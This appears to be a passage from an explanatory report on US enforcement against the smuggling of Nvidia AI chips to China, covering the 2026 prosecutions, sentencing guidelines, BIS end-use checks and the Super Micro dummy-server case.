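Nvidia told CRN that the complaint showed its due diligence working well, because the would-be smugglers had received no chips. That is fair in this case. But *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips. Huang said that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

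Nvidia told The Business Times (*Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*) that it sells mainly to established companies that build its chips into servers, and relies on them to help ensure that later sales are legal. The servers then go to cloud companies and data centers. Huang testified that the diversion happens "somewhere down the road", at a customer several sales away. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he called the supply chain too complicated to track. On this view, a manufacturer that sells to an authorized buyer and gets the right certificates has done what it can.

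Nvidia's own conduct is the best evidence that a chip maker can see well past its direct buyer. In the Georgia case, Nvidia wasn't selling to the Thai company or to English, yet it tried to find the end user, and its failure to do so stopped a $170 million order. Taiwanese prosecutors' papers indicate that staff must visit the site when a customer buys more than eight high-end servers, according to 24tv.ua's *Працівник Nvidia та 8 його спільників контрабандою постачали передові ШІ-сервери до Китаю*. Nvidia also stopped selling to the Singapore company Megaspeed after it had trouble inspecting some shipments. Unlike any single dealer, it sees orders that come through many server makers.

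Lawmakers from both parties made a version of this argument. Representative Brian Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness" and said Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed to Huang's past claims that Nvidia tracked every chip. If those claims were accurate, the company had information about where its chips ended up; otherwise, it was reassuring the public about something it hadn't checked. NYU had warned in 2025 that such assurances to Congress can backfire if a later case shows that the company ignored a high probability of evasion.

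Knowing that smuggling happens is legally different from knowing that a particular sale will lead to it. Section 764.2(e) requires knowledge of a violation in connection with the item. Suppose that one in twenty servers sold to Southeast Asia goes on to China. A manufacturer that knows this figure knows there is a serious problem, but the chance that any given server will be diverted is 5 percent, which is not a high probability. Huang's admission to the Senate therefore doesn't establish a violation. This argument weakens when a specific customer blocks an inspection, can't show that it has a working data center, or orders far more than it could use. If the manufacturer keeps selling to that customer, BIS can treat its failure to investigate as knowledge.

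Super Micro called the conduct alleged in the prosecution of its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a breach of its policies and an effort to get around its controls. The Justice Department alleges that the scheme used dummy servers to mislead inspectors, which supports the idea that parts of the company were deceived. In August 2026, after an independent review, Super Micro said that its current senior management hadn't known, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. The word "current" leaves out Liaw, who was a senior vice president and board member until his arrest. If a jury convicts him, the company will have to explain why a director's knowledge wasn't its own. Courts often attribute to a company what employees knew while doing their jobs, if they were acting at least partly for its benefit, but may not do so if the employee was cheating the company.

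BIS has begun requiring companies to make inquiries, so that it has less need to prove what they knew. The November 2026 rule does this for sales to data centers. For factories that make chips for outside designers, BIS already presumed that certain advanced chips were controlled AI chips unless someone showed otherwise, and Morrison Foerster explains that the same rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption. Nvidia has promised a new chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, according to Business Today. If the software works, Nvidia will find it much harder to claim that it could not see where a diverted chip went.

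## Criminal charges, pleas and sentences in the United States

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that the Trump administration had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling. By early December the press had reported a prison sentence for one of them, a year and a day. Prosecutors announce far longer maximum terms, from 10 years for a single smuggling count to 50 years or more for several counts together. They reach these maximums by adding up the charges, while judges set sentences by another method, which is why the two differ so much.

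### The charges that prosecutors combine

Most of the AI-chip cases include a charge of conspiring to violate ECRA, and some add counts for the exports themselves. A defendant accused of four shipments can therefore face five counts, one for the conspiracy and one for each shipment. Each count carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

Outbound smuggling, under section 554 of the federal criminal code, carries up to 10 years in prison. The offense also covers anyone who buys, conceals or helps to move goods before they leave the country, knowing that someone intends to export them illegally. A warehouse manager can therefore commit it without handling any export documents.

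The general federal conspiracy statute, section 371, covers agreements to commit any federal crime and has a maximum sentence of only five years. This makes it useful in plea bargaining, because a defendant who pleads guilty to only one count under it can't get more than that. An Armenian man who had smuggled controlled goods to Russia pleaded guilty to a single conspiracy count with a five-year maximum, according to the Department of Justice.

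Section 371 also makes it a crime to conspire to defraud the United States. An agreement to obstruct a federal agency's lawful work by deceit is enough, even if no money is involved, so the charge fits cases where somebody lies to export inspectors. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor for Super Micro, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including this kind of conspiracy, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment accused Sun of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection.

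Prosecutors can cite several statutes for the same conduct. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman charged in Operation Gatekeeper, lists both section 371 and the smuggling statute. The department announced a maximum sentence of 10 years for Gong, which evidently comes from the smuggling statute.

Money laundering carries up to 20 years a count and covers more than hiding the profits of a crime. Federal law also forbids sending money into or out of the country to promote certain crimes, including outbound smuggling. A wire transfer from Shenzhen that pays for servers can therefore be money laundering even if the buyer earned the money honestly. Greg Lui of Earthmade is charged with conspiracy to launder money, conspiracy to violate ECRA, and smuggling. Khaleej Times' *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of $300 million* (2026)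 gives his maximum sentence as 50 years. The two conspiracy charges account for 20 years each and smuggling for 10.

### How judges get from the maximum to a sentence

Federal judges start from guidelines that the US Sentencing Commission publishes. The guidelines are advisory, and judges go below them more often than above. Each offense has a starting level, which rises or falls with the facts of the case. A table then converts the final level and the defendant's criminal record into a range of months.

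The guideline for export offenses starts at level 26 if the defendant evaded "national security controls", and at level 14 in most other cases. An early guilty plea takes off three levels at the higher starting point and two at the lower one. A clean criminal record usually takes off two more. With no other adjustments, the ranges are:

| Defendant | Starting at level 26 | Starting at level 14 |
|---|---|---|
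| Convicted at trial, minor record | 63–78 months | 15–21 months |
| Early guilty plea, minor record | 46–57 months | 10–16 months |
| Early guilty plea, clean record | 37–46 months | 6–12 months |

Unlike in a fraud case, the value of the goods doesn't change the starting level. A dealer who smuggled $4 million of chips starts at the same level as one who smuggled $300 million, though a judge can weigh the volume of trade when choosing a sentence.

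It isn't clear which starting level applies to smuggling AI chips. The EAR puts these controls under "regional stability", in section 742.6, and the Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Benlin Yuan, another Gatekeeper defendant, cites that section. A defense lawyer could argue that a chip smuggler therefore evades no national security control and belongs at level 14. Prosecutors can answer that the controls' purpose matters more than their label, and that BIS adopted them to keep China from improving its weapons. The prosecutors' argument is probably stronger. If courts accept it, a defendant with a clean record who pleads guilty faces three or four years, rather than one year at most.

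Defendants convicted on several counts don't usually serve a separate sentence for each, because the guidelines group closely related counts into one calculation and the prison terms normally run at the same time. A conviction for this kind of money laundering adds two levels, which raises the bottom of the range by about 15 months, while the count adds 20 years to the announced maximum. Leading a scheme raises the level further. Prosecutors can ask for a lower sentence for a defendant who helps them convict others.

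### Forfeiture

A defendant convicted under ECRA must also give up the proceeds of the crime, any property used to commit it, and the goods themselves, even if they never left the country. Agents first seize the property, but the government doesn't own it until a court orders forfeiture. Prosecutors can also bring a civil forfeiture case against the goods without a conviction, and then need only show that the goods were more likely than not involved in a violation.

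Forfeiture matters most when a company has few other assets. Hao Global, the Texas company in Operation Gatekeeper, faces a fine of up to twice its gross gain. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called it a shell with "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). A large fine may therefore be impossible to collect, but agents already held chips and cash from the scheme.

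### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu, a naturalized American citizen from Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The court kept the case sealed until December. According to the Department of Justice, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Ganjei described the conviction as the first in an AI diversion case.

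According to court papers reported by The Wire China, Hsu bought the chips from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. In the first purchase, in October 2024, Hao Global paid $10.8 million for 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips, for a total of up to 480 chips at about $22,500 each. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was American, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. The boards went from North Carolina to New York, Singapore and Hong Kong.

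The next order was for 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, at $55.6 million. Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired Hsu $1.5 million in January 2025, and Hsu paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit two days later. This time Hsu named a Thai AI company as the end user. BIS agents detained the shipment in Atlanta in February. Lenovo calls the business a standard domestic sale to a customer who lied about its identity and its paperwork. Nothing in the court papers indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

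After Atlanta, Hsu's supply line ran through warehouses in the New York area. Prosecutors allege that Gong had workers there replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and that the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. In early May 2025 agents learned of pallets in a New Jersey warehouse, sent in an undercover agent and quietly removed the chips. The group apparently thought thieves had taken them. On 20 May someone connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million for their return, but wanted to inspect them first.

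Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data-center company, Asiacom Americas, allegedly organized the inspection, and at least four of his employees there took part. Federal investigators watched on surveillance cameras while the inspectors compared the relabeled chips with photographs. The $1 million then arrived in a government-controlled account, and agents detained the chips again when three trucks came for them the next day. Prosecutors also say Yuan discussed lying to American officials about who the customer was.

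Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted of conspiring to violate ECRA. Yuan and Gong have pleaded not guilty and are due to be tried by a jury in Houston. Press reports mention no verdict, and both are presumed innocent.

Hsu and others exported or tried to export $160 million of chips. Ganjei said that agents had kept about $100 million of them from going overseas, which leaves at most roughly $60 million that could have reached China. News coverage often gives the impression that all $160 million did. The wire transfers from China and the chips and cash that agents seized each came to more than $50 million. These two sums partly overlap because the wired money paid for some of the chips, so adding them together would count the same goods twice.

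Hsu was due to be sentenced on 18 February 2026 but does not appear to have been. The Wire China's account, published at the start of March and drawing on court documents from that week, reported the guilty plea but no sentence, and later press reports have not mentioned one. Judges often postpone sentencing a defendant who has pleaded guilty until the co-defendants' trial is over, especially if the defendant may testify. That would explain the delay, though nothing public shows that Hsu agreed to cooperate.

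Hsu faces at most 10 years in prison under the smuggling statute. If the judge starts at level 26, gives full credit for the plea and makes no other adjustment, the recommended sentence under the guidelines is roughly four to five years, or a little over three with a clean record. Organizing a scheme of this size could lengthen the sentence. According to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, the plea agreement includes a warning that a conviction could lead to Hsu losing American citizenship and being deported.

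Hsu's lawyers have an argument for leniency that they lacked when Hsu pleaded guilty. The government now licenses H200s for some Chinese buyers, so it no longer considers the chips Hsu sold too dangerous for China in every case. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staff member, told CyberScoop when it asked about the policy change that smuggled chips disappear to unknown users without any accountability, so even a supporter of legal sales would want to prosecute smugglers. This is a strong argument for prosecuting Hsu, but it is less helpful in deciding how long the sentence should be, because a judge is supposed to weigh how much harm the crime did.

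### The Florida case

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes the indictment of four people in the Middle District of Florida. In November 2025, agents arrested Hon Ning Ho and Jing Chen of Tampa, Brian Raymond of Alabama, and Cham Li of California. Ho and Li owned Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors say that the four used it to buy chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and that Raymond's electronics company supplied chips for the scheme.

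The indictment alleges that the group completed two exports, sending 400 A100s between October 2024 and January 2025, and attempted two more. The A100 came before the H100, and its TPP of 4,992 is just over the 4,800 threshold. Agents stopped the other two exports, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s.

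The group allegedly received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Because that figure is the money received and not the value of the chips, the case may be larger than a comparison with Gatekeeper's $160 million suggests.

Ho's charges show how quickly maximum terms add up:

- one ECRA conspiracy and four ECRA violations, 100 years;
- three smuggling counts, 30 years;
- one money-laundering conspiracy and nine money-laundering counts, 200 years.

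The maximum sentences add up to 330 years for Ho, 230 for Raymond, and 70 each for Li and Chen. If a jury convicted Ho on every count and the judge started at offense level 26, the two extra levels for money laundering would give a range of 78 to 97 months, or about six and a half to eight years, before any increase for leading the scheme. The four ECRA counts against Ho would affect the sentence less than whether Ho pleaded guilty.

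In May 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) still described the case as a set of allegations. Press reports mention no plea, trial or sentence since then, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

In the Texas and Florida cases, investigators had to find evidence of a plan to export the chips, because a sale between two American companies needs no license, whoever owns them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, sees a loophole behind these schemes: Chinese companies operating in the United States can buy advanced chips freely, so prosecutors can act only on the export and not on how a buyer uses the chips (FDD, 2026). It is right about the law, but closing that loophole would have made little difference in these cases, because neither Hao Global nor Janford was a Chinese company on paper. An American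 citizen owned Hao Global, and another owned part of Janford.

### The California sentence

On 12 June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026), published by the legal news service Law360. The defendant, who is unnamed in the report's public summary, was almost certainly Chuan Geng or Shiwei Yang, the two men charged in the ALX Solutions case.

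Both are Chinese nationals who were 28 and living near Los Angeles when agents arrested them in August 2025. The complaint accused them of knowingly exporting "tens of millions of dollars' worth" of AI chips to China, according to the Department of Justice. When it announced the arrests, the department said agents had searched the office of ALX Solutions and seized the men's phones, which held messages about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia.

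*Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reported that on 16 January 2026 a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to a conspiracy charge over AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars". The court, nationality, crime and value all match those in the sentenced case. The only other AI-chip defendant known to have faced charges in that court is Lui, whom agents arrested almost four months after the sentence. It remains unclear which of the two men went to prison and what happened to the other.

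A federal sentence of a year and a day can mean less time in prison than a sentence of exactly one year, because prisoners can earn up to 54 days a year off for good behavior only if their sentence is longer than one year. Someone sentenced to a year and a day can leave after about ten months.

The sentence is far below the 37 to 46 months that the guidelines suggest for a first offender who pleads guilty and starts at level 26, and is close to the ranges for level 14. The judge may have started at level 14, or may have started at 26 and gone well below the range because the defendant cooperated or played a small part. If the judge started at 14, defendants in the other cases can expect shorter sentences too. If the reason was cooperation or a minor role, the sentence is a poor guide to what Hsu or anyone convicted at trial will get.

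### The seventeen defendants

The joint statement of November 2026 gives totals but no names. The six known AI-chip prosecutions match both totals, but only if Hao Global counts as a defendant alongside the sixteen people. The statement refers to semiconductors in general, so it could include a case about other chips and leave out one of these, but the two matching totals make that unlikely. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the statement was mainly about, isn't among the six because the Justice Department was still investigating it and had announced no charges.

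| Case and court | Charges public | Defendants | Alleged value, and what it measures | Charges | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Central District of California | August 2025 | Chuan Geng, Shiwei Yang | Tens of millions of dollars: chips exported to China | ECRA violation | One defendant, almost certainly from this case, pleaded guilty in January 2026 and got a year and a day in June; no reported outcome for the other |
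| Janford Realtor, Middle District of Florida | November 2025 | Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li, Jing Chen | $3.89 million: money wired from China | ECRA conspiracy and violations, smuggling, money laundering and conspiracy to launder money (Li and Chen face only the conspiracy charge for laundering) | No reported plea or trial |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Southern District of Texas | December 2025 | Alan Hao Hsu, Hao Global, Benlin Yuan, Fanyue Gong | At least $160 million: chips exported or attempted | Hsu and Hao Global: smuggling and unlawful export activities. Yuan: ECRA conspiracy. Gong: conspiracy to smuggle | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty, no reported sentence; Yuan and Gong pleaded not guilty |
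| Super Micro, Southern District of New York | March 2026 | Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang, Ting-Wei Sun | About $2.5 billion: server sales in the alleged scheme | Conspiracies to violate ECRA, to smuggle and to defraud the United States | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is a fugitive |
| Thai orders, federal court in Georgia | March 2026 | Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly, Tommy Shad English | About $170 million: one order that the seller canceled | Conspiracy to smuggle and to violate export controls | No public indictment; a judge had ordered Zheng held without bail |
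| Earthmade, Central District of California | October 2026 | Greg Lui | Over $300 million: servers sent to China | ECRA conspiracy, smuggling, conspiracy to launder money | No reported plea or trial |

The figures in the value column cannot be meaningfully added up because they mix sales, wire transfers, attempted exports and an order that never shipped. Super Micro's $2.5 billion, which is still an allegation against Liaw and Chang, accounts for most of the "billions of dollars' worth" in the government's statement.

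### Who faces charges, and how soon

Most of the defendants are middlemen who ran small businesses, including trading companies, a consulting business, an IT firm for internet cafes and a real-estate company that had no real estate. Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, is the only one who held a senior post at a large manufacturer. Prosecutors haven't charged Lenovo, Super Micro or Nvidia, and they have announced no charges against the Chinese buyers. In the Texas case, court papers identify Fortune Global as the company behind many of the orders. According to The Wire China, a Shenzhen logistics company called Shengda appears to control Fortune Global. Prosecutors have announced no charges against either company.

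Chang is the only one of the seventeen whom the government describes as a fugitive. That reflects whom prosecutors choose to charge, and perhaps also which charges they make public. Almost all the defendants lived in the United States or came there. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Taiwan, and its treaty with Hong Kong is suspended, so an indictment of a buyer in Shenzhen would probably not lead to a trial. A suspect who stops over in Europe may be extradited, however. Germany extradited the Armenian defendant, and in another case Greece extradited Dimitrov, a Bulgarian, in August 2024. Dimitrov's father and another co-defendant are still at large, according to the Department of Justice (2026).

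Agents made arrests fastest in two cases where they had already stopped shipments. They arrested Hsu in May 2025, about seven months after the first purchase, and the Florida defendants about 13 months after the first alleged exports. The Georgia and Super Micro arrests came about 29 months after the alleged schemes had begun or the big order was placed, and the grand jury indicted Lui about 32 months after the order for 27 servers. David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends such cases, told Gerut that most investigations take years, and that cases under investigation in May 2026 might not produce charges for several more. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so they have until 2029 for exports made in 2024. Prosecutions in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how much smuggling took place that year.

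### Sentences in comparable cases

Only one AI-chip case has led to a sentence, so other export cases give a better idea of what judges do. The Department of Justice's *Two Defendants Sentenced to Prison for Conspiring to Illegally Export Weapons* concerns Peter Biar Ajak and Abraham Chol Keech, who tried to send American weapons to South Sudan. They pleaded guilty to an ECRA conspiracy and an arms-export conspiracy and were sentenced to 46 and 41 months in prison, respectively. Both terms fall within the 37-to-46-month range for a first offender who pleads guilty at level 26, and both are less than a fifth of the 20-year maximum for the ECRA count.

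In Hsu's district, a man who hid dozens of guns in water heaters bound for Honduras pleaded guilty to outbound smuggling and was sentenced to 30 months, a quarter of the 10-year maximum, according to the Department of Justice's *Texas man sentenced for attempting to illegally traffic firearms and ammunition*. Dimitrov, the Bulgarian extradited from Greece, had spent 38 months in custody when the judge sentenced him to time served.

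All four sentences are under four years, but these cases involve guns and other goods, and a judge may treat a case involving processors differently. The California sentence is about 5 percent of the maximum if the plea was to an ECRA conspiracy, and about 20 percent if it was to the conspiracy charge with a five-year maximum.

Sun is the next defendant with a known sentencing date, 8 September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Sun pleaded guilty under an agreement with prosecutors, who haven't said whether Sun will testify. Under the sentencing guidelines, obstructing an investigation normally adds two levels, but helping to convict a company's co-founder could subtract more than that.

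## Inspections, audits and the Super Micro case

American agents can't search a data center in Shenzhen, so they rarely find smuggled chips at their destination. So far they have relied on tips, shipping and bank records, seizures, and inspections of the supposed buyer. In the largest prosecution, over servers made by Super Micro, the defendants allegedly staged an inspection with fake machines.

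### How diversions come to light

A tip can reach investigators before anything ships. In the Georgia case, BIS received a tip about two years before border officers found the most direct evidence of intent on a phone. Tips are useful for starting investigations, but agents usually need other evidence to finish them.

Shipping and bank records take longer to collect but are harder to explain away. Dollar payments between foreign companies generally pass through American banks, which keep records that prosecutors can demand. Company-1, the unnamed Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case, allegedly paid through institutions in Manhattan's federal court district, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Bank records show who paid and when, but not where a server went, so investigators have to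 match them with freight documents or messages.

Officials can also detain a shipment while they examine it, or seize it from its owner. BIS reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures of all kinds of goods in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025. Stopping a shipment preserves evidence and keeps the chips out of China, but American officers can do it on their own authority only while the goods are in the United States. They cannot use this power on a server shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian warehouse.

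Manufacturers also audit their customers. A server maker knows the serial number of every machine it has sold and can refuse a customer's next order, which is often quicker than any government sanction. But its auditors work for a company that profits from the sale, and its sales staff may outrank them.

### What an end-use check can prove

An end-use check is a visit by US officials to confirm that an item is where, and with whom, it was said to be. BIS makes a pre-license check before it approves an export, to see whether the buyer is genuine, and a post-shipment verification after delivery, to see whether the goods are there. Until November 2026, exporters needed no license to send H100 servers to most companies in Malaysia, so BIS had no applications to prompt a pre-license check and could normally check only after the servers had arrived.

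The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) explains how a post-shipment verification works. Specialists in the United States pick out risky shipments from shipping records, license files and intelligence reports. An export control officer, usually based at an embassy, then visits the end user, and the specialists recommend one of three ratings:

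- favorable, if the buyer is using the item as the rules and any license allow;
- unfavorable, if there are signs of diversion, unauthorized use or another violation;
- unverified, if the officer couldn't finish the check, for instance because the buyer wouldn't cooperate or the officer couldn't find the buyer.

After an unfavorable or unverified rating, the specialists are supposed to put the company on an internal watch list so its next license application gets more scrutiny. An unfavorable rating should also start an investigation.

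Export control officers have no police powers abroad, so a visit depends on the consent of the host government and, in practice, of the buyer. In China the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits, and for years it could block a check by not scheduling it. In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy to discourage these delays. If a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS begins moving the company to its Unverified List, which restricts how exporters may sell to it. After another 60 days, BIS begins adding it to the Entity List. The policy punishes the company for its government's conduct, which is harsh on an honest buyer, but the buyer is often the only party in the country that BIS can pressure.

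Even a completed check proves fairly little. An officer who sees 100 servers with the right serial numbers knows only that they were there that day. The owner could send them to China the following week or already be renting them over the internet to a company in Beijing. If the officer sees only sealed boxes, the check doesn't confirm that the servers are inside.

Checking a small sample of servers can be enough to detect large-scale diversion, provided that the officer chooses the sample and tests the machines. Suppose a buyer should have 100 servers but has sent half of them to China. If the officer picks ten serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines running, the chance that all ten are present is about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700. If only five servers are missing, the chance is 58 percent, so these checks often miss small diversions. The calculation assumes that the officer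 can tell a real server from an imitation, which requires switching it on.

### How many checks BIS can make

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. These included 54 pre-license checks and 1,786 post-shipment verifications. Export control officers posted abroad did about 88 percent of all the checks.

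BIS had very few officers to do these checks. Axios (2025) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that there were 12 and that BIS wanted 30. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 put the number of officers at 25, according to Mondaq. Twelve officers would have had to do about 135 checks each in 2025, more than two a week, on goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts.

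According to the inspector general, BIS selected 174 of the 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024 for post-shipment verification, about one in 10,000. That ratio overstates the gap in coverage, because most of the exports were ordinary goods that didn't need inspection. The delays after selection are more worrying. Of the 642 verifications approved for China and Hong Kong between 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and specialists hadn't closed the other 76 on time. Half of those 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS had left 13 Chinese parties with bad results off the watch list and had failed to open five investigations.

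BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The case system can't send reminders, so supervisors had to look through the files one at a time. BIS accepted both of the inspector general's recommendations. The 23 missed checks covered goods worth about $1.75 million, roughly the price of six H100 servers. The audit is therefore better evidence of weak management than of lost AI chips. It also didn't cover Southeast Asia, where most of the alleged chip diversion took place.

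BIS requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, up from a budget of $235 million in 2026, according to Mondaq. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that the request includes 290 more enforcement agents, 57 staff to develop leads and help prosecute cases, 38 engineers who could testify in court, and 40 more export control officers abroad. Congress may approve less. For 2026, the administration had asked for $303 million, $68 million more than BIS got.

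Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call (2026). BIS counts about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, more than its whole budget, but only about $16 million for 2024. A few large settlements with companies account for much of the difference. Agents in Southeast Asian warehouses are unlikely to bring in as much, since the shell companies in smuggling cases have little money.

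More staff also won't fix a case system in which BIS loses track of its checks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that BIS had no long-term plan for its workforce, even though its funded positions grew from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024 (GAO). BIS used most of the recent growth for controls on Russia and for a new office on communications technology.

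### The case against Liaw, Chang and Sun

Super Micro, also written Supermicro, is a San Jose company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. It accounts for about 9 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and was a senior vice president and director. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors unsealed the indictment in New York on 19 March 2026, the day agents arrested Liaw and Sun in California.

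The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarizes the allegations. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of Company-1 to order servers as if for Company-1. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and Company-1 took delivery elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, though nobody had a license to do so.

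Prosecutors say that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least about $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They haven't said what share of all the purchases reached China, so the total they allege was diverted lies somewhere between the two figures.

About a fifth of the sales, by value, took place in those weeks. The Diffusion Rule would have required licenses for Southeast Asia from mid-May. In January 2025, the month the rule came out, Liaw allegedly wrote to a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The message is ambiguous evidence of a crime, because a seller with an honest customer would also want to ship before the license requirement began. Prosecutors say that in other encrypted messages, the defendants, Company-1 and the brokers discussed where in China to send the servers and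 how to hide the scheme from Super Micro's compliance staff. If jurors see messages like these from Liaw, he will find it hard to argue that he believed Company-1 was a real end user.

### The dummy servers

Super Micro's compliance team noticed how much Company-1 was buying, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's account of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang is accused of controlling the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor, and helping to produce false leases to make it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for its purchases.

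Prosecutors say that the defendants filled a warehouse with non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers for an audit in August 2025, after the real servers had gone to China, and that they staged thousands of replicas over the course of the scheme. Sun allegedly sent photos and videos of the replicas to a company auditor who was supposed to be doing the inspection but was instead "off-site enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense, according to KION, a California television station.

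In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent an officer to do a post-shipment verification. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same replicas, used a hair dryer to loosen and move labels and serial-number stickers, and put the machines back in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. Sun then made false statements to the officer, according to the indictment.

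Switching on one machine should have been enough to expose the replicas. The warehouse was also suspicious, because AI servers lose value quickly and a company that had spent billions of dollars on them would normally be running them. At $282,000 each, the price in the Earthmade case, the servers that allegedly left for China in the spring of 2025 numbered about 1,800, or somewhat fewer if many held the newer B200 chips. Running 1,800 of them takes about 18 megawatts, so an auditor would have learned more from Company-1's electricity bills than from photographs.

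### Pleas, trial and the company's review

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to four counts. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, they include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment had only the first three, so prosecutors added obstruction later. Sun's sentencing comes about six months after Liaw's trial is due to start, which would let the judge consider any testimony Sun gives.

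Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due in November 2026, but at a hearing on 10 June his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena and argued that the company's response could include documents that would help the defense. The judge moved the trial to March 2027 (Rubenfeld 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The government still has to prove its case against Liaw and Chang, who are presumed innocent despite Sun's guilty plea.

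In a letter to investors in March, Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, called the company a victim of schemes that had deceived its compliance team and federal authorities (Supermicro (2026)). Its independent directors then hired a law firm and forensic accountants to conduct the review that found no evidence against current senior management. When the company announced the result on 20 August, it said it had also disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development, and dismissed some of them.

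According to Supermicro (2026), the reviewers did not find that the company "directly sold export-controlled products to known restricted parties or locations". Both that finding and the indictment could be correct, because prosecutors don't allege such sales. In their account, Super Micro sold servers to Company-1, which no rule then barred from buying them, and others sent the servers on. The reviewers looked at Company-1 and only "a selection" of other buyers of restricted products.

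In 2024, after the accounting firm EY resigned as Super Micro's auditor, a board member examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to get around the controls. That earlier review is a reason for caution because the alleged scheme was already under way, as Gerut (2026) notes in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. Gerut also reports that the August announcement did not mention the grand jury subpoena or four Super Micro employees whom Taiwanese authorities had detained for questioning in July.

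### Did the inspections work?

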